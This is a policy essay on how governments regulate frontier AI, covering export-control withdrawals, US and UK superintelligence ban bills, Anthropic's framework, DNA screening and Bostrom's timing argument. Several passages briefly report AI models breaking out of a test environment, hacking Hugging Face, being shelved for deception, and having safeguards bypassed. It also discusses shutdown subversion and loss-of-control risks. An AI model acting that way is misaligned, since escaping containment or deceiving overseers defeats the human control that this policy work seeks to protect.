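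The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, but this does not affect its powers over general-purpose models. Open-weight models are a greater limitation, because a recall would do little about copies that people had already downloaded. Officials would have to act before such models were released, when they have the least evidence.

### How Washington stopped two models without a licensing law

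The US federal government has no equivalent of these laws, but it has used export controls to make a developer withdraw models. On 12 June 2026, after Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards were bypassed, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models at the time. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

Export controls let the government require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to people abroad or to foreign nationals inside the United States. A chatbot company can't easily tell which of its customers are foreign nationals, so an export rule can make it hard to sell a model to anyone. The episode involved hacking, but export controls could presumably also be used against a model that helped people make weapons.

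Trump's executive order of the same month had described a much milder, voluntary scheme that gave the government up to 30 days' early access to new models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, an article in the legal publication Lawfare described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system with many open questions.

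The description is persuasive. A company can sell a model without asking permission, but it still needs something like a licence if officials may pull the model afterwards and companies have seen them do it. After June, a sensible company would want to know that the government had no objection before it launched anything. A defender of the administration could reply that the export controls responded to a particular security failure, and that no company has to submit its models in advance. That is formally true, but it is less reassuring to a company that depends on the same officials' goodwill.

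This informal system can stop a dangerous model much faster than California or the EU could. But a licensing law would normally specify what companies had to prove, how long officials had to decide and where to appeal, while Nolan reported in August that the administration was keeping its review rules secret. That secrecy makes it hard to know whether officials test for weapons uplift at all, or whether they treat companies they dislike the same as those they favour.

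### The dispute over preemption

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's warning against "50 discordant" state standards. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

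Preemption means federal law overrides state law where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved a subject for itself. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. His lawyers can ask a court to strike it down, but they must base the case on the Constitution or a federal law. Congress has not passed a law on frontier safety that could replace the state ones. SB 53 remains in force, and New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January.

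Companies can reasonably object to dozens of different state rules, especially if each state defines a dangerous model differently. The California and New York laws are a weak example of this problem, because New York copied most of California's text. Both laws also let state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, though Davis Polk noted that no such rule existed. Federal preemption without a federal replacement would therefore reduce conflicts mainly by removing companies' duties altogether, and weapons safeguards would again depend on voluntary commitments.

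### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a federal alternative in September 2025. According to *S. 2938*, a summary on the legislation tracker LegisLetter, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to give the department whatever it requested, including code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

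The Department of Energy is a natural choice because it includes the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, which has already helped Anthropic recognise dangerous questions about them. The bill provides for classified tests, so officials could check whether a model has knowledge that the company's own staff may not be allowed to see. The department would also try to break the models' safeguards with methods at least as good as real attackers' methods.

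However, the bill mainly requires companies to take part in testing. According to LegisLetter, a developer that cooperated fully could deploy its model even if the results were alarming. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards or licensing and options as drastic as nationalisation. Congress would then decide whether to create a power to block deployment. Testing models before creating that power makes sense if officials need experience with the tests to set a pass mark, but a dangerous model could reach the market in the meantime.

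The bill also applies to open-weight models, because publishing the weights counts as deployment. Officials could therefore test such a model before copies spread, whereas a recall would come too late. A drawback is that the department would hold the weights of several companies' best models, making it an attractive target for spies. The Sanders and Casar bill goes beyond testing and would create a separate Department of Artificial Intelligence.

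### What Anthropic proposes, and what it stands to gain

Anthropic also wants binding rules. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. These companies would have to test for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. The proposal is narrower on weapons than SB 53 because these four priorities don't include chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

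Anthropic's proposal is much stronger on outside checks. Within six months of such a law, each company would have to let at least one independent evaluator see its most capable models and the unredacted version of its latest risk report. The evaluator would publish a review stating any disagreement with the company about how serious the risks were. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for a lenient evaluator, and suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depended for payment on the company it was judging.

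Anthropic offers options for blocking a model instead of a single recommendation. An agency could act if a company skipped a required evaluation or did not give the evaluator enough time or access. It could also act if the company's assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency might then fine the company, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. In one version, the agency would first have to persuade a court.

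Another option would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk. This would protect companies from hostile officials, whom Anthropic has some experience of dealing with. But if the company and its evaluator both concluded that a model was safe enough, government scientists who disagreed could do nothing, so the choice of evaluator would matter a great deal. Most of these remedies would also apply only after release, so someone could misuse the model before the agency acted.

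Anthropic has an interest in rules like these. It already publishes risk reports and admits outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost competitors that do neither. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from the proposed channels for companies to report rivals that copy their models, and from the proposed antitrust exemptions for sharing information about threats.

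Other parts of the proposal fit this suspicion less well. Fines would grow with a company's revenue, small developers would be exempt, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. Anthropic also opposes preemption unless Congress passes rules at least as strict as the strongest in its proposal, and it supported SB 53, which several industry groups opposed. The company's motives are mixed, as OpenAI's probably are when it calls for mandatory testing, so legislators should judge each provision by what it would do. They should look most closely at the option that limits what the agency may decide, because it could leave the agency with little real power to block models.

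### Screening orders for DNA

Some safeguards do not involve AI models. Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that make it, a service called gene synthesis. These companies can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and, if they find a match, check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. Anthropic's framework would require it of gene synthesis companies and of manufacturers of benchtop machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves.

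The main argument for screening DNA orders is that it works no matter which AI model an attacker used. Neither a classifier on Claude nor a European recall can stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home. But anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence still has to obtain the DNA, even if all the advice came from a human expert.

In the earlier example of an attack with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the overall chance was about 0.8%. If AI made three of the steps certain, it would rise to about 6%. If screening then cut the chance of obtaining the DNA from 50% to 5%, the overall chance would fall to about 0.6%, slightly below the original chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a barrier at a physical step remains useful as models improve, provided that AI doesn't also help people get around it.

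Screening should also produce alarms that are easier to handle than those from a chatbot classifier. Suppliers receive far fewer orders than AI companies receive messages, and each order comes with a customer's name, a payment and a delivery address. A supplier can call a university to ask about an order, while an AI company often knows little more than a user's email address. Vaccine researchers would still face delays, because they order some of the same sequences an attacker would want.

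The case for making it compulsory is the same as for AI safeguards, since careful suppliers bear the cost and an attacker needs only one careless supplier. A national law could bind every supplier that sells in the country, but an attacker elsewhere might find a supplier that no such law covers.

Screening also does not prevent the use of chemical or radiological weapons, or of a pathogen that someone takes from nature or already keeps in a freezer. The researcher in Anthropic's bird flu case appeared to have physical samples already, and a state programme could make its own DNA. Checking against a list of known threats may miss a harmful sequence newly designed with AI. Anthropic's proposal therefore covers "known or predicted hazards", although predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do is much harder than recognising a familiar one.

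For those cases, the framework recommends measures to limit the damage, such as monitoring for unfamiliar pathogens, stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers and improving ventilation in hospitals and schools. These would also help against natural epidemics, so they would be worth some of their cost even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. They would cost AI companies very little, because governments and the biotechnology industry would pay for them, and that is a reason not to accept them as a substitute for rules on the models.

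## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the British proposal for a ban

California, New York and the European Union regulate how companies build more capable AI, but none forbids superintelligence. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is a broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill with a similar aim.

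The early signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* listed five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among them, and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute counts more than 71,000 people who have signed, including 5,000 who did so through the campaign group Ekō.

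Anyone can sign the statement, so the number of signatures doesn't measure expert opinion. The signatories also don't all fear the same thing. The statement's introduction mentions people losing their economic role and civil liberties as well as possible extinction, so someone could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone.

### What would satisfy the two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence does not name anyone to decide when scientists agree. The international panel that reviews AI risks for governments could report what most experts think, but someone would still have to decide how many dissenters a "broad" consensus allows. It also matters who counts as an expert, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that would profit from building it.

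Scientists would also need evidence about a system more capable than any they had tested. Engineers can learn whether a new aircraft is safe by flying a prototype, because a crash would kill only a few people. If a prototype superintelligence escaped, researchers might not get to run a second test. Experts would therefore have to rely on tests of weaker models and on a convincing explanation of why the same methods of control would keep working. The word "will" makes the condition stricter, because scientists might agree that someone could build superintelligence safely and still doubt that a company in a close race would do so.

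Most experts might be persuaded if researchers understood why their methods worked and the methods had held up through several generations of models. A few would probably hold out much longer, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on superintelligence.

Public support is easier to measure, but a poll, a referendum and a vote in a legislature could produce different results. The statement also doesn't specify which public. A superintelligence built in California could affect Nigerians as much as Americans, but only the Americans would have a vote. An AI-discovered cure for a common cancer, or a good advertising campaign, could also raise support quickly without making the technology safer.

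Still, requiring public support guards against a danger that requiring scientific consensus on control does not. Kokotajlo worried about a superintelligence that follows instructions exactly, but only for a handful of people. Scientists could correctly call such a system controllable, and everyone else would still have good reason to refuse it.

### The argument for a ban, and where critics disagree

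The case for a prohibition can be set out in four steps:

1. Leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed fairly soon.
2. Nobody yet knows how to keep it under control.
3. Losing control of it could cause harm that nobody could undo, including human extinction.
4. Therefore nobody should build it until people know how to control it.

Melanie Mitchell and Darrell West expect human-level AI to take much longer and doubt that the companies will build superintelligence soon. Their doubt makes a ban less urgent but doesn't make superintelligence any safer to build. Their view is also harder to defend than it was in 2025. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI capable of building better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the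 world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Few people in the industry dispute that the control problem is unsolved. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That percentage is a guess. His admission is better evidence, since he would know if Anthropic had a plan. Jensen Huang of Nvidia comes closest to disagreeing, because he thinks each company can take responsibility for releasing its own products safely.

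Trump rejects the claim of catastrophic harm and has called warnings about AI risk a "hoax", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that the harm could be catastrophic but argues that this does not settle the matter, because people also die while waiting for the benefits. Darren Jones, a former British minister, accepts the danger but called instead for a treaty on "the regulated and safe development of superintelligence" that would not be "a ban on innovation".

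The argument also assumes that a ban would prevent superintelligence from being built, but many opponents reply that rival companies or countries would keep developing it.

### Whether it is really a ban

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley who signed the statement, denied that it proposed a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think could cause human extinction.

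Such a demand has precedents. For example, a company can't build a nuclear power station in the United States until the regulator has approved its plans, and people don't generally call this a ban on nuclear power. Russell's description also counters the criticism that the signatories want to give up superintelligence forever.

But the nuclear company knows which agency to apply to and what it has to prove, and it can get its permit by proving it. Under the Future of Life Institute's conditions, an AI company could produce excellent evidence of safety and still have to wait for scientists to agree and the public to approve. Public approval isn't a safety measure, although there are good democratic reasons to require it. Russell is right that the prohibition is conditional, but it would work like an ordinary ban until a government creates a way to judge the conditions.

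### The lives that a delay could cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the most serious case that waiting is itself dangerous. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of these deaths.

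His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone immediately is *x*, launching increases average life expectancy when

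(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would fall to about 33%.

The more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, when it may be safer. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero if the risk is already low. Waiting makes the most sense when safety research progresses steadily but fairly slowly, since a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting achieves little if there is hardly any. If the risk is extremely high and never falls, the best choice in the model is not to launch at all.

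A rough calculation shows how much safer a delay must make the launch to be worthwhile. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the people alive. Suppose superintelligence could prevent all such deaths but has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If it were launched now, 90% of people would survive on average. If waiting a year cut the risk to 9%, 91% of the remaining 99.25% would survive, or about 90.3% of people alive today, so the delay would be barely worthwhile.

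Bostrom's basic timing model requires a larger reduction in risk to justify waiting, because it assumes everyone has the same chance of dying each year regardless of age. If people have an average of 40 years left, 2.5% would die during each year of waiting, more than three times the real proportion. A year's delay would then have to cut a 10% risk to below about 7.8%. The model therefore overstates the harm of a short delay, but overstates it less for a long delay because today's population would age in the meantime. Nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the risk, so neither calculation can determine how long to wait.

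The usual reply to Bostrom is that extinction is irreversible, whereas people who delay superintelligence can still build it later if they learn that it would have been safe. This is a strong argument if future generations count. Bostrom's paper deliberately considers only people who are already alive, though in it he notes his earlier finding that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. Someone who is dying now, however, can't wait for superintelligence to be built later, so a delay is as irreversible for them as a disaster. The disagreement is therefore partly about whose lives to count, and more safety research can't resolve that part.

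The comparison with surgery has another weakness. A heart patient risks only her own life and can refuse the operation, but a company that launches superintelligence risks the lives of people who would have refused. People with less time left also have reason to accept a higher risk. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with ten years left would live longer on average at any risk of death below 67%, while a person with 60 years left would do so only at a risk below 25%. Public consent matters more when the gamble suits some people much better than others, and this is a good reason for the statement to require it.

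For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. However, his plan assumes that a finished system is reasonably safe during the pause. Unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026, and a superintelligence would presumably be harder to contain. The statement would avoid this danger by prohibiting development as well as release.

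The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the acceleration that Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supports "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader in the online discussion of the paper expected people to quote it as a general argument for speed. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but that this approach could be one part of a more complete view. Even so, opponents of a ban can fairly ask its supporters how many deaths they would accept for each year of delay.

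Supporters can reply that they don't want to give up AI medicine. The introduction to the statement says that AI tools short of superintelligence could bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". If they could, the only lives lost to a ban would be those that superintelligence alone could have saved. This reply works only if the law still allows those tools, which is hard to guarantee when the same general abilities make a model useful for medicine and dangerous in other ways.

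### Polls and the Team Human campaign

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's own polling agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. The other 31% chose neither. The low support for the status quo suggests that companies lack strong public backing for what they are doing now. But the institute campaigns for a prohibition, and it is easy to agree to wait until something is safe when nobody mentions a downside.

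The Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 asked broader questions. It found that 73% of respondents were concerned that companies had done too little, but 55% supported slowing AI development, so some people who were worried did not support that remedy. The drop from 64% to 55% doesn't show that support for restrictions has fallen, because the first figure is about superintelligence and the second is about AI in general. Support for a ban would probably be lower if the question mentioned lost medical treatments or competition with China, and higher if it mentioned extinction.

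On 3 October 2026 more than 60 online creators, including the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt and the engineer Mark Rober, launched Team Human. They ask their followers to call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", according to the Center for AI Safety, which supports the campaign. The creators have 300 million combined subscriptions, but Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) noted that these are not individual people or signatures. The campaign proposes monitoring specialised chips and creating an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. A slowdown would affect more of today's AI than a ban on superintelligence would, but it might not stop anyone from eventually building superintelligence.

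### ControlAI and its supporters in Parliament

The idea of a ban has gone furthest in Britain through ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers had backed ControlAI's call to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the effort. The names on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

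Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI before it won the 2024 election. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel complained that the government had still not introduced a bill, and proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. The Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026. The peer who opened the debate cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

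Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post make a short speech for a new law. He told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill. That is fewer than had backed ControlAI's general campaign, though a politician can call superintelligence a security threat and ask for regulation without wanting to make it a crime.

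### What the draft bill would forbid

ControlAI wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer. Its published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously harm the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police.

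A court would therefore not have to decide whether a machine outperforms people on essentially all cognitive tasks. But the definition covers a different set of systems from the one the Future of Life Institute describes. A program that could disable police networks might qualify even if it could do nothing else and a person directed every attack. Judges would also have to decide what a system could do to the state without testing it in a real attack.

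The draft also restricts what might lead to superintelligence. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers and what those customers use it for. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These precautions would include filtering training data, the method O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested on small models.

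Under the draft, an AI has a weapons skill only if it can use that skill "independently", but this includes cases in which people merely carry out its directions. The draft would apply to a model that could lead a novice through making a weapon. It would probably not apply to one that could only assist an expert who made the important decisions, like the scientists in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic found the same gap in its own classifiers.

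Anyone who deliberately improved one of the four skills could go to prison for life, because the draft treats this as helping to develop superintelligence. The same maximum applies to automated AI research if the AI chooses the direction of the work without a person approving each important stage in advance. Courts could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be $2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The court would normally also have to order the model destroyed.

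Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. This would stop companies from avoiding the ban by writing their own rules, but it could also prohibit useful work. For example, a security firm that trained a model to break into computers in order to find and repair their weaknesses would be deliberately improving a forbidden skill.

Recklessness would also be a crime. If a developer's work had materially improved one of the skills, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work would contribute to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. The presumption could apply to most new frontier models, since their hacking ability has risen quickly. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the minister for AI told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably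 complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*).

The draft goes furthest beyond the American state laws in letting a government act even when a company has broken no rule. If one of the skills approached a level that posed a material risk to national security, a minister could order a company to stop using a model for up to six months, and could renew the order. A government could use this power if a trial showed that a model greatly helped novices to make biological weapons, whereas California could act only if the company had broken its own plan or another rule in the Act.

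Russell's description of the statement does not fit the British draft. The draft has no clause for lifting the prohibition if scientists reach a consensus or the public approves, so Parliament would have to change the law. A company that had learned to control superintelligence would still commit a crime by building it, because the definition depends on what the system can do.

The ban on development would also apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom. It could affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but would not cover a model that an American company built entirely in the United States. Operating such a model in Britain would still be illegal. Because the ban would not cover development abroad, the draft would oblige the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold ministerial meetings on the subject at least twice a year.

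### The British government's position

The government does not support the bill, though it was still considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support and time for debate. Sobel's was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November, but was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, secured a separate debate for 19 November, the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

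The government explained some of its reasoning in September when it rejected a different proposal, a legal power to shut down an AI in an emergency. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", a spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), adding that blocking models in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. That is a good reason to expect little protection from a national ban, but a weaker reason to let companies build superintelligence in Britain, since a government can forbid something at home while it negotiates with others. A guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI recommends that Britain do both.

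The commentary also points out that the AI Security Institute can test companies' models only with their consent. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The government replied that Anthropic and the institute still worked closely together, but while testing requires a company's consent, the institute can't guarantee that anyone outside the company will examine the most dangerous models.

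By December, Burnham had accepted much of Sobel's argument about the danger, but not the ban. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and that the global agreement he wants from the G20, the "Manchester Compact", should rest on this principle. He wants countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must be open about risks, that independent experts must check their work, and that AI must stay out of the hands of bad actors. Taken literally, the first requirement would rule out a superintelligence that nobody could control. Burnham has not said whether a company that failed to meet that requirement would have to stop.

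## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar sponsored in the US Congress, would require companies to stop building AI that nobody could control. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also forbid systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to help people design weapons of mass destruction. The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

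The sponsors argue that the bill would hold companies to their own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, they cited Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their technology became unsafe, along with Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause. They complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. This is a little harsh, since Anthropic built its weapons classifiers to comply with its policy and OpenAI had interrupted some of its training in August. But several companies have weakened their promises to pause, which they could not do under a statute.

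### Two definitions in three weeks

Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold for superintelligence than their release of 23 September does, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted. Both thresholds are lower than the Future of Life Institute's. The table also includes the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on testing AI, whose definition LegisLetter summarises.

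| | How the AI must compare with people | Range of abilities | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Significantly outperform all of them | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Ban until scientists and the public agree |
| Summary of 3 September | Match or exceed them, or be easy to modify so that it does | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Permanent ban |
| Release of 23 September | Exceed them | "Most domains" | Permanent ban |
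| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Match or exceed them, work alone for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape control | Most domains | Government testing |

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" could determine whether the ban applies to a model that already exists. Suppose a model is better than people in 30 of 100 domains, equal to them in 40 and worse in 30. It would be superintelligent under the summary because it matches or exceeds people in 70 domains, which is surely a broad range, but not under the release, because it exceeds them in only 30.

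OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, Astra may have met the sponsors' definition of superintelligence within hours of when they published it. The later wording avoids that result and is closer to what most people mean by "superintelligence."

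Neither version specifies which humans the AI has to outperform. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the latest models score more than twice as high as leading virologists did working alone, but only about as high as teams of them, so whether the models exceed human performance depends on which comparison is used. A court would also have to decide how finely to divide cognitive tasks into domains, such as whether virology, chess and tax law each count as one. A model could meet the definition under one division and not under another.

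The bill's second test avoids some of this. A system also counts as superintelligent if it has "sufficient capabilities" to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, ControlAI praised this test because it targets the dangerous kind of AI without having to predict how such an AI would work. The group's own British draft takes the same approach. But prosecutors would have to prove that a system could overthrow the government before it had tried, and nobody could safely test that directly. The definition describes the danger well but would be very hard to use in court, which is probably why the bill also lists warning signs.

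### What the bill would forbid

The Act would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Its rule on precursor traits covers more conduct. Del Schlangen reports in the libertarian magazine Reason that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the traits, and that deployment includes a company's internal use.

The word "possess" matters most for open-weight models. Any student, laboratory or business that kept a downloaded copy of a model with a forbidden trait would possess it. A recall does little about copies that people already have. A ban on possession at least gives the authorities a way to pursue those copies, though it would be difficult to enforce on private computers. The word "fund" could cover investors. The rule on internal use closes a gap in laws that apply only when a product goes on sale.

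Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That matches the EU's threshold and is a tenth of California's. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. Most software that uses AI would not be paused, but the threshold is low enough to include any new model in the same class as Claude or Astra.

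The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established its rules and a process for reviewing models. That could take a long time, because Congress would first have to fund the department and the Senate would have to confirm its secretary. For comparison, a New York state senator proposed giving an office more than two years to write minimum standards for the same kind of company. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving the department unfinished, or end it quickly by having the department write weak rules.

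Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, after the pause, companies would submit a plan before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. California, New York and the European Union require no such permission. The department would also monitor frontier models throughout their lifecycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would advise it.

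People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. American companies normally get their charters from a state such as Delaware, so the federal government could not simply cancel them. Schlangen's article refers to "federally chartered AI companies", which suggests that the bill would require AI developers to hold a federal charter instead.

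The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison makes sense for a machine that could overthrow the government. It is less convincing for the precursor traits, because a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas someone who builds an atomic bomb knows what they are building.

### The six precursor characteristics

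A precursor characteristic is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and Schlangen counts six on the bill's list. Five of them are the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions and hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The sixth is probably the capacity to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors' 3 September announcement listed among the dangerous abilities the bill would ban.

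These capabilities pose different dangers. An AI that improves AI could plausibly lead to superintelligence, and deception or resistance to shutdown would make a superintelligence harder to control. Skill in designing weapons is dangerous mainly because a person could use it to do harm, and a model could be highly skilled at this without being on the way to superintelligence. Casar seems to have wanted the bill to cover both dangers. In the 23 September release, he said it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons.

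### Present models, trait by trait

Hacking is the easiest trait to assess. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI has since judged that Astra can exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems on its own. Any reasonable definition of hacking would probably include this.

The trait concerning AI research is more difficult. On 5 November the evaluator METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen thinks that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" "needs no adverb", so a model that automates research is covered no matter how much it speeds it up.

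The word is less clear than he suggests. The trait refers to automating "the process" of AI research, which might mean the whole process, from choosing a question to training the next model. A model that writes most of the code while people decide what to build has automated much of that process but not all of it. On that reading, the case would depend on whether the model can "greatly accelerate" the research.

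METR's estimate does not translate directly into how much AI speeds up research. If the earlier pace is 1, the present pace is 2, and AI caused 60% of the increase, then the pace would have been about 1.4 without AI, so AI made progress about 43% faster. If AI caused 90% of the increase, it made progress about 82% faster. "Most" of a doubling can therefore mean anything from a third faster to twice as fast. Many people would call even the low end a great acceleration in an industry that spends so much to get ahead by a few months, but a judge might not consider it enough to justify a prison sentence.

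The deception trait, as Roll Call describes it, is much too broad. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor, which implies that the predecessor was somewhat deceptive too. A model can also have the capacity to deceive without misbehaving. Any model that can write a convincing con artist for a novel, or bluff at cards, can produce statements that would deceive someone. The trait would need to be limited to something like systematically misleading the people responsible for the model.

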